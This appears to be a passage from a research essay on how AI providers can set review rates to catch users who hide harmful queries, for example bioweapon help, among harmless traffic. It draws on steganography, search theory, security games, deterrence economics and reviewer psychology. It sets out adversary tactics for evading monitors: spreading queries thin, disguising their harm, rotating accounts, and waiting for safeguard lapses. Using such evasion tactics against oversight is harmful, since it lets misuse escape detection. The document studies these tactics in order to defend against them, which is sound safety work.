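To keep *V* small as *n* grows, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. She can then send a number of bits proportional to √n. If she tries to send more, either Willie detects her or Bob cannot read the message.

Alice and Bob also need a shared secret, and Ker notes that in steganography the secret must grow at least in proportion to the message. An adversary using an AI model already has this secret, because they play both Alice and Bob and know which of their own queries matter.

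The law also assumes that hiding the message changes the traffic at least slightly, which is less certain to hold. If Alice could imitate innocent traffic exactly, she could hide an amount proportional to *n*, and no test would find it. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, show that for many channels the law holds if no mixture of the other signals looks the same as silence. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that the law is not universal, since some models of steganography allow linear growth.

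In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) think perfect imitation is unlikely for complicated material such as digital photographs, because nobody knows exactly what normal photographs look like. Harmless queries may be easier to imitate. In Sun and colleagues' examples, harmless users ask for the same pieces as the adversary, so the adversary does not need to imitate anything.

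The exponent can also rise above one half when the sender knows how the warden checks images. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which the sender used the warden's own detector to choose where to hide the message. The safe amount grew as about n^0.85 for n up to 16,000 images, so a hundred times as many images would hide about fifty times as much. This was probably because the detector barely reacted to changes in some of the images. When the two sides had different detectors, the sender could generally hide less and the exponent fell, even if the sender's detector was better. This supports keeping monitors private, as Greenblatt's plan did.

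The analogy fails, in the provider's favour, if even one harmful query is unmistakable, because the square-root law assumes that each item gives only weak evidence, which chance variation can hide. If a monitor recognises half of the harmful queries with certainty and never mistakes a harmless query for one of them, it catches the adversary on average at the second harmful query, even among a million harmless ones. The law therefore describes campaigns in which every harmful query looks slightly odd but none is clearly harmful.

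A campaign with a definite end is also easier to hide than one that continues indefinitely. Ker (2008) shows in *Steganographic strategies for a square distortion function* that a sender can hide more information in a fixed batch of objects than in an endless stream of the same kind.

### Who gains from the extra time

A slow campaign gives the provider time to improve its monitoring. Suppose reviewers have a 1% chance of catching each harmful query, and on day 150 a better monitor raises this to 5%. An adversary who sends 100 queries in the first month faces a 63% chance of detection. One who spreads them evenly over 300 days sends half of them after the improvement and faces a 95% chance.

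The provider can also run the new monitor on old records. If it has kept everything, it can recheck the 50 harmful queries already sent and has a 92% chance of catching the campaign that same day, with half of the answers still to come. If it keeps records for only 30 days, it can recheck ten, and the chance is 40%. Under that policy, it would have nothing left to recheck for someone who finished in the first month. Old records are also useful when new information comes from outside. If the police arrest one member of a group, investigators may understand queries that looked harmless a year earlier, if the provider still has them.

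The longer a plot lasts, the more likely it is that someone outside the provider will tip it off. A friend may grow worried, or a supplier may report an odd order. If the chance of a tip-off is 2% each month, the cumulative chance is 22% over a year and 52% over three years. This chance does not depend on the review rate, so it applies even to a campaign whose disguise fools every reviewer. The provider may also retire the model before the campaign ends, forcing the adversary to continue with a successor whose safeguards they have not tried.

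But the successor may also be more capable. If a new model can give in 10 answers what used to take 100, then at a 5% chance of catching each query, *P*, the chance of catching at least one, falls from 99.4% to 40%. Waiting for that model would help an adversary more than adding any number of harmless queries.

Waiting also gives the adversary more chances to exploit a sudden failure of the safeguards, like the one Clymer and colleagues simulated. Providers do have lapses. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms for months. But an outsider would have to learn of a lapse in time to use it.

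Openly available models also improve, and an adversary can run them without any review. At 300 queries a month with one in 100 harmful, a campaign that needs 100 harmful queries takes almost three years. If an open model could give the same help in eighteen months, the adversary would do better to wait for it than to risk detection on a watched service. Review would have delayed the attack by eighteen months, which helps only if others use the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or fixing vulnerable software.

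## How review rates should rise with the harm of a query

If a new model gives in 10 answers the help that used to take 100, each answer contributes ten times as much to the harm, and the review rate that suited the old model is too low. The provider does better to review dangerous queries more often than to review more of everything, because most queries are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and reviewing those protects nobody. How much more often depends on how much harm the provider will tolerate and on how the adversary chooses queries.

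### A budget for missed campaigns

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the imaginary developer turns vague risk levels into numbers, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage a year, and deploys a model only if the estimated risk stays below a threshold *T*. The same threshold can set a review rate. If *a* campaigns begin each year and an undetected one does expected harm of *H*, a provider that misses a share *e* of them allows yearly harm of *a* × *e* × *H*. To keep that within *T*, the tolerated miss probability has to be

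e = T/(aH)

With ten campaigns a year, $1 billion of expected harm from each one missed, and a tolerance of $100 million a year, *e* is 1%. For small *rs*, the review rate that the detection formula then requires is

r ≈ ln(1/e)/(ks)

If reviewers recognise half of the harmful queries they read, a 100-query campaign calls for reading about 9% of the traffic it hides in.

Nobody knows *a* or *H* with any precision, but the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in them. If either is ten times larger than the provider thought, *e* falls to 0.1% and the review rate has to rise by only about half. Errors in *k* and *s* matter more. If reviewers recognise half as many harmful queries as the provider believed, the provider has to read twice as much.

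The harm per query, *h*, is H/k, so the formula can also be written as

r ≈ (h/H) × ln(1/e)/s

For projects that do the same total harm, the review rate should therefore rise in proportion to the harm per query. If a project needs 50 queries instead of 100, the required rate rises from about 9% to about 18%. The rate stops rising when *r* reaches 1 and every query is read. With *s* at 50%, catching 99% of seven-query campaigns requires reading 96% of queries, and reading every query would still miss more than 1% of campaigns with six or fewer.

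In the extreme case, a single answer is enough to cause the harm. Reviewers who read every query and recognise half of the harmful ones would then miss five of the ten campaigns, and the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, fifty times the budget. To meet the budget, reviewers would have to recognise 99% of the harmful queries and read them before the model's answer went out. In practice, that means software that blocks the answer or holds it until a person approves it.

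### If the adversary ignores the review rates

Most providers work with a fixed number of reviewers rather than a fixed tolerance for harm, so they want to know how to divide a limited number of readings. Koopman asked a similar question about aircraft hours. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, sets out the standard solution, which is to put each unit of effort wherever it adds most to the chance of detection, given the effort already spent.

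Suppose a submarine is in one square of sea with probability 80% and in another with probability 20%. Searching the correct square with *y* units of effort finds it with probability 1 − exp(−*y*). The searcher puts the first 1.39 units into the likelier square. By then the chance that the submarine is there and still unfound has dropped to 20%, the same as for the other square, so the searcher splits any further effort equally between the two.

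For query review, harm takes the place of probability. Say that all campaigns need *k* queries but some do more harm than others, that harmful queries are equally common at every level of harm, and that adversaries don't change their plans in response to review. A campaign then leaves expected harm of about H × exp(−krs), and the provider should keep adding readings wherever most harm remains. The result is

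r = ln(h/h₀)/(ks)

Queries less harmful than the cut-off *h₀* get no review, and the cut-off depends on how many reviews the provider can carry out. Above it, every tenfold increase in harm adds the same number of percentage points to the review rate. Under the risk budget, the rate also rises with the logarithm of harm if campaigns have the same length and differ only in total harm. The rate should therefore rise slowly when a query is more harmful because it belongs to a worse project, but in proportion to harm when the query supplies a larger share of the same project.

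Koopman's solution relies on each extra unit of effort achieving less than the one before. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended it to cases where the chance of detection depends on effort in some other way. Query review would be such a case if every query did its own separate harm and got at most one reading. The hundredth reading would then be as useful as the first, and the provider should read all of the most harmful queries before starting on any others.

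### If the adversary looks for the weakest point

An adversary who knows the review rates can use them to choose what to ask. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) studies guards who commit to random patrols and an attacker who watches them before choosing a target. Los Angeles airport used earlier methods of this kind to set its checkpoints and dog patrols. Kiekintveld and colleagues wanted methods that could also handle air marshals, who cannot cover all of the more than 29,000 flights that US airlines fly each day.

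Their method starts with the most attractive target and guards it until it is no better for the attacker than the next one. It then guards both until they are no better than the third, and continues until the guards run out or some target is fully covered. If a successful query is worth *h* to the adversary and a detected one is worth nothing, the expected gain is h(1 − rs). Setting this equal to the same value *v* for every kind of query that gets any review gives

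r = (1 − v/h)/s

Queries worth less than *v* need no review, because this adversary would never choose them. If the adversary also loses *L* when detected, the required *rs* becomes (h − v)/(h + L). When *v* is zero, this is the earlier condition for deterrence, G/(G + L).

Under the rule, the review rate rises steeply and then levels off. With *s* at 50%, an adversary can still expect $50 million from a query worth $100 million, even if every such query is read. A query worth $10 million is less attractive than that even if nobody reads it, so the rule leaves it unread.

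One answer from an AI can make the next more valuable, whereas the targets that airport guards protect keep the same value. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) shows that familiar properties of attacker-defender games can fail when a successful attack changes what remains to be attacked. The usual rule still applies at each step if the value of what comes later is added to the immediate payoff. For a provider, *h* should likewise include any later harm that an answer makes possible.

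### The three rules side by side

The table compares the rules for a hypothetical service that gets 1 million queries a month on sensitive subjects. In the wrong hands, 900,000 of these would do $1 million of harm each, 90,000 would do $10 million each and 10,000 would do $100 million each. We assume that reviewers recognise every harmful query they read. With *e* at 1%, the risk budget then requires about 12,000 readings a month, and the table uses the same number for the other rules. The search-theory column also assumes that each campaign consists of 100 queries.

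| | Risk budget | Search theory | Security game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate, low-harm queries | 0.46% | 0.93% | 0 |
| Review rate, middle-harm queries | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Review rate, high-harm queries | 37% | 5.5% | 90% |
| Highest chance that a $1 billion campaign escapes | 1% | 57% | 100% |
| Expected harm from a fixed mix of 100 campaigns | $5.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
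| Most that an adversary can expect from one query | $63 million | $94 million | $9.7 million |

The last three rows each test the rates against a different adversary. The first wants to do $1 billion of harm and can do it with 1,000 low-harm, 100 middle-harm or 10 high-harm queries. The second is a fixed mix of 90 low-harm campaigns, 9 middle-harm campaigns and 1 high-harm campaign, each of 100 queries, which would do $28 billion of harm without review. The third needs only one answer and picks the query that is the best bet. Each rule does best against the adversary it is designed for and can do very badly against another. For instance, the security game leaves low-harm queries unread, so it never catches someone who uses a thousand of them for one project.

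Much of the difference comes from how many chances the provider has to catch the adversary. If the adversary in the security game needed *k* answers instead of one, the provider would have to equalise H(1 − rs)^k, and the rule would become a logarithm much like the one from search theory.

A provider doesn't know which adversary it faces, but it can combine the rules by keeping the risk budget's rates for low- and middle-harm queries and reading every high-harm one. This raises the number of readings by half, to about 18,000. The chance that a $1 billion campaign escapes stays at or below 1%, and the most that anyone can expect from one query falls to $9.6 million, slightly less than under the security game. Reading every high-harm query is feasible because there are so few of them. The combination works this well only because the example's reviewers never miss anything and read the high-harm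 queries before the answers go out.

### Why heavier punishment cannot replace review

Reading more queries is expensive, so a provider might consider harsher penalties instead. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who weighs the expected gain from a crime against other uses of their time. If that person is indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as well as a 20% chance of a $500 fine. Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs little to impose, so in Becker's model the best policy for such offenders is a very large penalty with a probability of conviction close to zero. The case for this policy is stronger if offenders dislike risk.

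Certainty of punishment deters offenders more than severity does if they like risk. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. A patient adversary, who gives up time and money to avoid detection, does not seem to enjoy risk, so by Becker's reasoning severity should work at least as well as certainty.

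But an AI provider can't set prison sentences, and its own heaviest sanction is a ban. Becker's solution also wouldn't stop the campaigns that people start despite the threat of punishment. If reviewers caught only one campaign in a thousand, almost all of those people would finish, however harshly the courts punished the few who were caught. Harsher penalties also do more damage when innocent people receive them. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, counts the conviction of innocent people among the harms of enforcement and notes that it weakens deterrence, because obeying the law no longer keeps a person safe.

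In practice, enforcement increases with the seriousness of the crime, though not in proportion. According to Becker's figures for 1965, American police and courts spent an average of about $500 on each reported offence across the seven felonies, and almost $1,000 on each murder.

### Treating middling and extreme requests alike

Stigler's best-known point is that people who have already decided to break the law have no incentive to commit the lesser crime if the expected punishment is the same for both. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, they may as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to commit the lesser crime marginal deterrence.

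An AI provider can make the same mistake by using a single category called "dangerous". Suppose a user would gain 20 from a moderately dangerous query and 100 from an extremely dangerous one, and would lose 50 if caught.

| Chance of being caught, middling query | Chance of being caught, extreme query | Expected value, middling | Expected value, extreme | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
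| 20% | 20% | 6 | 70 | Sends the extreme query |
| 60% | 60% | −22 | 10 | Sends the extreme query |
| 20% | 80% | 6 | −20 | Sends the middling query |

Tripling the review rate for all queries deters the user from sending the moderately harmful query but not the extreme one. Focusing the extra review on extreme queries leads the user to send a less harmful query instead, and reviewers have far fewer queries to read if extreme ones are rare.

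A uniform review rate also favours an adversary who can get the same help from fewer queries, since fewer queries mean a lower chance of being caught. Stigler points out that criminals likewise have a strong incentive to commit a few large crimes instead of many small ones, because the chance of at least one conviction grows with the number of offences. Raising the review rate in proportion to the harm per query removes the advantage of using fewer queries.

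The provider can vary either the penalty or the rate of review according to a query's harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, analyse a regulator who monitors all acts at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them differently. A random sample of all traffic resembles this, because reviewers don't know what kind of query they will open. Mookherjee and Png find that expected penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For an AI provider, that would mean ignoring trivial breaches, warning people about small ones and saving bans and police reports for serious ones.

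*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that the argument for graded sanctions depends on every act having the same chance of detection. If the authorities can aim enforcement at particular acts, the best sanction is the same for each act. This suits a provider with few sanctions to choose from. It can ban people for both moderately and extremely harmful queries, and deter the extreme ones by reviewing a larger share of them.

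### How many harmless queries reviewers read for each harmful one

Raising the review rate for dangerous queries requires software that can find them, and almost everything the software flags will be innocent. For each harmful query that it flags, the number of harmless ones is roughly

false-positive rate/(harmful share of traffic × share of harmful queries flagged)

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives:

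| Harmful share of traffic | Harmless flags per harmful one, if the monitor flags 50% of harmful queries | If it flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 200,000 | 2 million |

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, 2,000 flags take one person about a month and 20,000 take most of a year. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful queries, finding each one takes twice as much work. The next section discusses how well people keep recognising something they see once a month or once a year.

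These numbers put the cut-off *h₀* in practical terms. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5. With 2,000 harmless flags for every harmful query, it costs about $10,000 to have a person review one harmful query. Greenblatt's figure of $1,000 in damage per cybercrime query would not justify that cost unless catching one query prevented many others, or cybercrime was much more common than one query in a million. Preventing $10 million of harm would repay the cost a thousand times.

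Dividing traffic by subject greatly reduces the number of harmless flags reviewers have to read. If all the harmful queries in the middle row are about biology, and biology makes up 1% of traffic, then one biology query in 10,000 is harmful, and biology reviewers read 20 harmless flags per case instead of 2,000. Greenblatt's separate service for biologists has this advantage. The real gain would be smaller, because honest questions about viruses look more suspicious than honest questions about recipes, which would raise the false-positive rate.

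Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who look up patients' records without a good reason. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center logged about 1.8 million accesses to its records on a typical workday and that its software raised more than 30,000 alerts. That is far more alerts than the hospital's privacy officers could investigate, and the alert rate, about 1.7%, is seventeen times the rate in the table.

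### Ranked queues and random samples

When there are too many flagged queries to read, it makes sense to start with the most suspicious. In Greenblatt's example, ranking the queries raised the chance of catching a campaign from 9.5% to 99.4% for the same amount of reading. Reading a random sample is therefore close to a waste of effort when the ranking can recognise the adversary's queries.

The reason to keep a random share is that the ranking may be wrong. Hong distinguishes the detection probability that a searcher calculates from the true one, which depends on where the target is. In the example with two squares, a searcher with 1.39 units of effort maximises the calculated probability by spending them all in the more likely square, which gives a 60% chance of success, compared with 50% for an even split. But if the submarine is in the other square, that plan has no chance of finding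 it, while the even split still has a 50% chance. Hong shows that no one can design a plan that maximises the true probability at every moment.

Hong also considers searches in which the experts disagree. Planners usually merge the experts' maps into one and plan the search from that, but Hong gives examples in which they would have done better to make a plan for each map and combine the plans. A provider whose biologists disagree about which questions are dangerous could similarly give each biologist's ranking its own share of the readings.

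However, a small random sample of all traffic is a weak backup to the ranking. If a service gets 100 million queries a month and its reviewers read 10,000 of them at random, a 100-query campaign that the ranking doesn't flag has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. Reviewers will soon come across a trick that thousands of fraudsters use, but they will almost certainly miss a lone adversary with a new one.

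Reviewers also learn little from the sample about how much the ranking misses. If they find nothing in *n* random readings, they can be 95% confident that the true share of harmful queries is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 readings, that limit is 3 in 10,000. On this service that would be 30,000 harmful queries, or 300 campaigns of 100 queries each, so finding nothing in the sample doesn't rule out a disaster.

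The same 10,000 readings are much more useful within a sensitive subject. If they all come from 1 million biology queries, a 100-query campaign has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample, and finding nothing means there are probably fewer than 300 harmful queries, or three campaigns. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise what they read. If they recognise only half of the harmful queries, the chance of catching the campaign falls to 39% and the upper limit rises to six campaigns. Most of the random readings should therefore go to subjects where one missed campaign would be terrible, with a few spread over the rest in case an adversary has disguised the subject.

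Randomness also helps against an adversary who has learned how the ranking works. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, point out that any fixed order of investigation lets a determined attacker choose the attacks that reviewers would investigate last. Suppose reviewers can investigate only one of two kinds of alert each day, and an undetected attack is worth 2 to the attacker if it triggers the serious kind and 1 if it triggers the minor kind. If reviewers always investigate the serious kind, the attacker triggers the minor kind and gains 1. If they investigate the serious kind on a random two-thirds of days and the minor kind on the rest, the attacker can expect only 2/3 from either.

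In Tong and colleagues' full model, the attacker knows the policy, the waiting alerts and all past investigations, but not which alerts the defender will choose next. The team trains software to find the best attack on a given policy, then the best policy against those attacks, and repeats the process. The resulting randomized policies beat the alternatives in tests on network intrusion and fraud, and still did in nearly all cases when the attacker differed from the one the team had assumed.

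Research on audits reached a similar answer. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) credits Blocki and colleagues with first modelling an audit as a security game, but notes that they treated alerts as fixed targets, which does not suit a database where new alerts keep arriving. Yan and colleagues have the auditor draw the order of alert types at random and cap the time spent on each type. Without a cap, a surge in the first type drawn could use up all the auditors' time. The chance of catching an employee is then the sum, over all alert types, of the chance that the misuse triggers that type multiplied by the share of those alerts that auditors reach.

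Yan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy of this kind is computationally hard even if the order is fixed, but their approximate solutions beat simpler rules on the hospital's logs and on a set of credit applications. They assume that attackers can barely affect the number of innocent alerts. That is reasonable for a hospital but less so for an AI service that anyone can join, where the caps would matter more.

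### When nobody knows how harmful a query is

All of these rules take *h* as given, but a provider doesn't know *h* when a query arrives. The question about epoxy might come from a boat-builder or from someone who intends harm, and its harm also depends on what the person already knows and will ask next.

When a query's harm is uncertain, the provider can use the average. If a query has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm and otherwise does $1 million, its expected harm is about $11 million, and the provider can treat it as a middle-harm query. Software can judge the answer as well as the question, and the answer often shows more clearly what someone could do with it. For safeguard tests, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when there are many routes to a danger, the developer should pick tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. A provider that is unsure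 how to rate a query could be similarly cautious and rate it by the worst project the query would plausibly serve.

Misjudging harm does more damage under some rules than others. If the provider in the comparison mistakes high-harm queries for middle-harm ones, the search-theory rate falls only from 5.5% to 3.2%. The risk budget's rate falls from 37% to 4.5%, and a ten-query campaign's chance of escape rises from 1% to 63%. A steep schedule also gives the adversary a strong reason to make dangerous queries look mild. Under the risk budget, the chance of escape is about 10% if five of the ten queries are classed as low-harm, and 95% if all of them are. A provider that has less trust in its harm estimates should therefore use flatter review rates and read more of the queries that look harmless.

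An account's history can improve the estimate. Stigler describes sentencing as a statistical problem in which the court estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour, more accurately the longer it observes them. The monitor in the previous section marked 30% of harmful queries and 10% of harmless ones, so each mark triples the odds that an account is hostile. For an account with a one-in-a-million chance of seeking $100 million of harm per query, the expected harm of the next query is $100. After eight marked queries in a row, it is about $650,000 if the marks are independent, which gives the provider good reason to read the ninth.

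This fails against an adversary who opens a new account for every few queries, or who asks only what many harmless users also ask. In those cases, no estimate based on the query or the account separates the adversary from everyone else, so the provider has to rely on linking activity across accounts, checking identities or limiting who can use the model for that subject.

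## How reliably people recognise rare dangerous material

With 2,000 harmless flags for every harmful one, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag sees a harmful one about once a month. In most examples so far, the reviewer is assumed to recognise it half the time. Psychologists have measured how well people find rare items, mostly in images, and the results suggest that rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them.

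### Rare targets in images

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays, and say whether each contained a target. When half of the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. They missed 16% when one in ten pictures contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of items that contain a target.

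Trained people also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe later asked newly trained airport screeners to look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

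The most convincing comparison comes from breast screening, because it used the same images twice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that expert readers missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

One harmful query in 2,000 flags is a prevalence of 0.05%, far lower than most experiments use. Mitroff and Biggs came closer to that rate in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches in the phone game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. People playing a game have little at stake, and some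 items may be harder to see, so I put less weight on the 27% than on the mammogram results.

### What the misses cost in extra reading

Detecting 95% of campaigns requires an *rs* of 3.0% if a campaign needs 100 queries and 26% if it needs ten. The table shows how much a provider would have to read if its reviewers did as well as the people in these two studies.

| Recognition probability (*s*) | Where it comes from | Review rate needed, 100 queries | Review rate needed, 10 queries |
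|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Mammograms, cancer common | 3.4% | 29% |
| 70% | Same cancers, clinical work | 4.2% | 37% |
| 92% | Game, items in over 1% of searches | 3.2% | 28% |
| 27% | Game, items in under 0.15% of searches | 11% | 96% |

Making up for the drop in the mammogram study would take about a quarter more reading, which a provider could probably manage, but making up for the drop in the game would take more than three times as much reading as planned. If the provider expected its reviewers to recognise 92% of the dangerous material they read and they recognised only 27%, it would detect 58% of 100-query campaigns instead of 95%.

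Extra reading makes up for lapses of attention, because each further harmful query that reviewers read gives them another chance. It doesn't help them recognise a query that looks innocent without its context. Suppose 40% of an adversary's harmful queries look innocent on their own, and a reader misses 30% of the others through inattention. One reader recognises 42% of the harmful queries. A second, independent reader raises that to 55%, but adding more readers can't raise it above 60%. If seeing the rest of the conversation made every harmful query look suspicious, a single reader would recognise 70%.

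### A higher bar or a hasty answer

A reviewer who misses dangerous material may have been unable to tell it from harmless material, or may have noticed something odd but decided it wasn't odd enough to report. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two kinds of material apart "sensitivity", and the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting something the "criterion". A reviewer who reports anything that seems 60% likely to be dangerous in the first week might raise their criterion after a month of false alarms and report only what seems 80% likely.

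*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one: their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

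This is fairly good news for a provider, because reviewers who can still tell dangerous material from harmless material might catch more of it by reporting more, though with more false alarms. But instructions may not be enough to change how readily they report. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, told 71 professional screeners how common threats would be, yet their threshold for reporting a threat still took about 20 minutes of screening to settle. They seemed to adjust more to what they saw than to what they had been told.

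Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, instead attributed misses of rare targets to haste. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among other objects and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when 50% of searches contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. Many had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed the button for "absent".

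Those volunteers took less than three seconds per picture on average. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a flag is unlikely to make the same mistake often, although it takes little effort to let reviewers reopen a case. Haste doesn't explain all the misses, since miss rates stayed fairly high when Wolfe's group penalised fast answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies the group tried, only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

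### From pictures to text

Email is closer to what a provider's reviewers read. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), people doing simulated office work handled 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the emails. The security company Kaspersky points out that the study was small and that all 33 participants were students.

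As software removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The same could happen at an AI provider whose software blocks the obvious cases before anyone sees them. Ranking has the opposite effect when it raises the harmful share of the queue. If that share rises from one in 2,000 to one in 20, reviewers have less to read and should also recognise more of the harmful material in it.

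However, deciding whether a short query is dangerous is more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture, and rarity can have the opposite effect on sorting. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer. A biology reviewer who sees hardly any dangerous questions might start reporting mild ones.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In the meta-analysis, people raised their threshold for reporting a target more when they were told after each item whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers at an AI provider seldom learn that a query they cleared was harmful, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often they miss harmful queries.

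Reviewing a long transcript is more like reading an X-ray, because the reader has to find one bad step among hundreds of harmless ones and can give up too early. I expect rarity to increase misses in transcripts, as it does in pictures, but for single queries it's unclear whether rarity increases or reduces them. A provider can't use the 30% miss rate from a mammogram study as its own in either case.

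### When experts disagree

A reviewer can read attentively and still clear a query that a colleague would have reported. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to rate the risk that someone could misuse the results of four real student projects. Between eight and eleven reviewers rated each project on a five-point scale, and for some projects the ratings covered four of the five points. The reviewers also disagreed about what to do, and their estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology could be research of this worrying kind ranged from 3% to 100%.

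These experts had four to eight pages of background on each project, much more than a chatbot query provides. However, Greene and colleagues chose projects that were worrying enough to merit review but did not legally require it. Experts would presumably agree more about a blatant request for a weapon.

For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts to test which biology questions AI models refuse. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus to be included. *BioTIER* still describes the boundary of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line". A provider's reviewers don't have time for three rounds, and they also have to decide on queries where no consensus is possible.

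When reviewers disagree, the chance of catching a campaign depends on how its queries are divided among them. Suppose 30% of reviewers would report a campaign's queries and 70% would clear them. If one reviewer reads ten of the queries, the chance that the provider catches the campaign is 30%. If ten different reviewers read one each, the chance is 97%, but the provider would also receive reports on nearly every innocent user whose questions are equally borderline. It could require a second reviewer to agree before it acts, which would reduce the chance of catching the campaign to 61%. Dividing the queries also gives each reviewer less context, so it would not suit a project like the boat-builder's.

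### Tired reviewers and AI assistants

How long airport screeners work may affect their performance less than how many images they have to check per minute. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, but Buser's 71 screeners worked for an hour without getting worse at telling threats from harmless items, though those who had no breaks reported more distress. In a four-month airport trial with sessions of up to an hour, screeners found fewer threats as a session went on only when they had to check many images per minute.

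Overloaded reviewers may also rely more on an AI assistant that summarises each flagged conversation and suggests a verdict. Buser cites earlier research in which people relied more on automation when their workload was high.

Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of harmful queries and a reviewer working alone recognises 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The result depends on how they work together:

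| Arrangement | Harmful queries recognised |
|---|---|
| Reviewer reports whatever either of them finds suspicious | 94% |
| Reviewer always accepts the assistant's verdict | 80% |
| Reviewer sees only what the assistant passes on | 56% |

A reviewer who always defers to the assistant appears to improve, from 70% to 80%, but no longer catches anything the assistant misses. An adversary would then only need a disguise that fools the software. Microsoft's terms provide for an AI model to read first, which saves labour but risks the lowest of the three figures. Reviewers could instead write down their own verdict before seeing the assistant's, although this would save less time.

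### Putting known fakes in the queue

Airports test screeners and keep them alert by adding fake threats to their work. Software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of real bags, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was fake. An AI provider could similarly add invented harmful queries to the flags its reviewers check. If these made up 3% of the queue, a reviewer would see about 60 of them a month along with the one real case.

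*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting extra known targets in a search task helps people find the real ones. Students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

But the benefit was limited to the kinds of target shown in the fakes. When people had to look for two letters and all the fakes showed one of them, they got better at finding only that letter. A provider that copies its fakes from last year's cases may therefore do little to help its reviewers recognise a new kind of campaign. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that, in simulated screening, adding fakes did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

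Even if fakes did not make reviewers more attentive, they would let the provider estimate *s*. If reviewers find 70 of 100 fakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. To catch 95% of 100-query campaigns, a cautious provider would plan for 61% and read 4.8% of traffic, rather than the 4.2% needed at 70%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side takes about 900 fakes, or six weeks' work for ten reviewers.

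Judging individual reviewers takes longer. Buser analysed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years and found that about 100 fakes per person gave a rough but usable measure of performance. More are needed when the results affect someone's job, or when most people score so well that their results are hard to tell apart.

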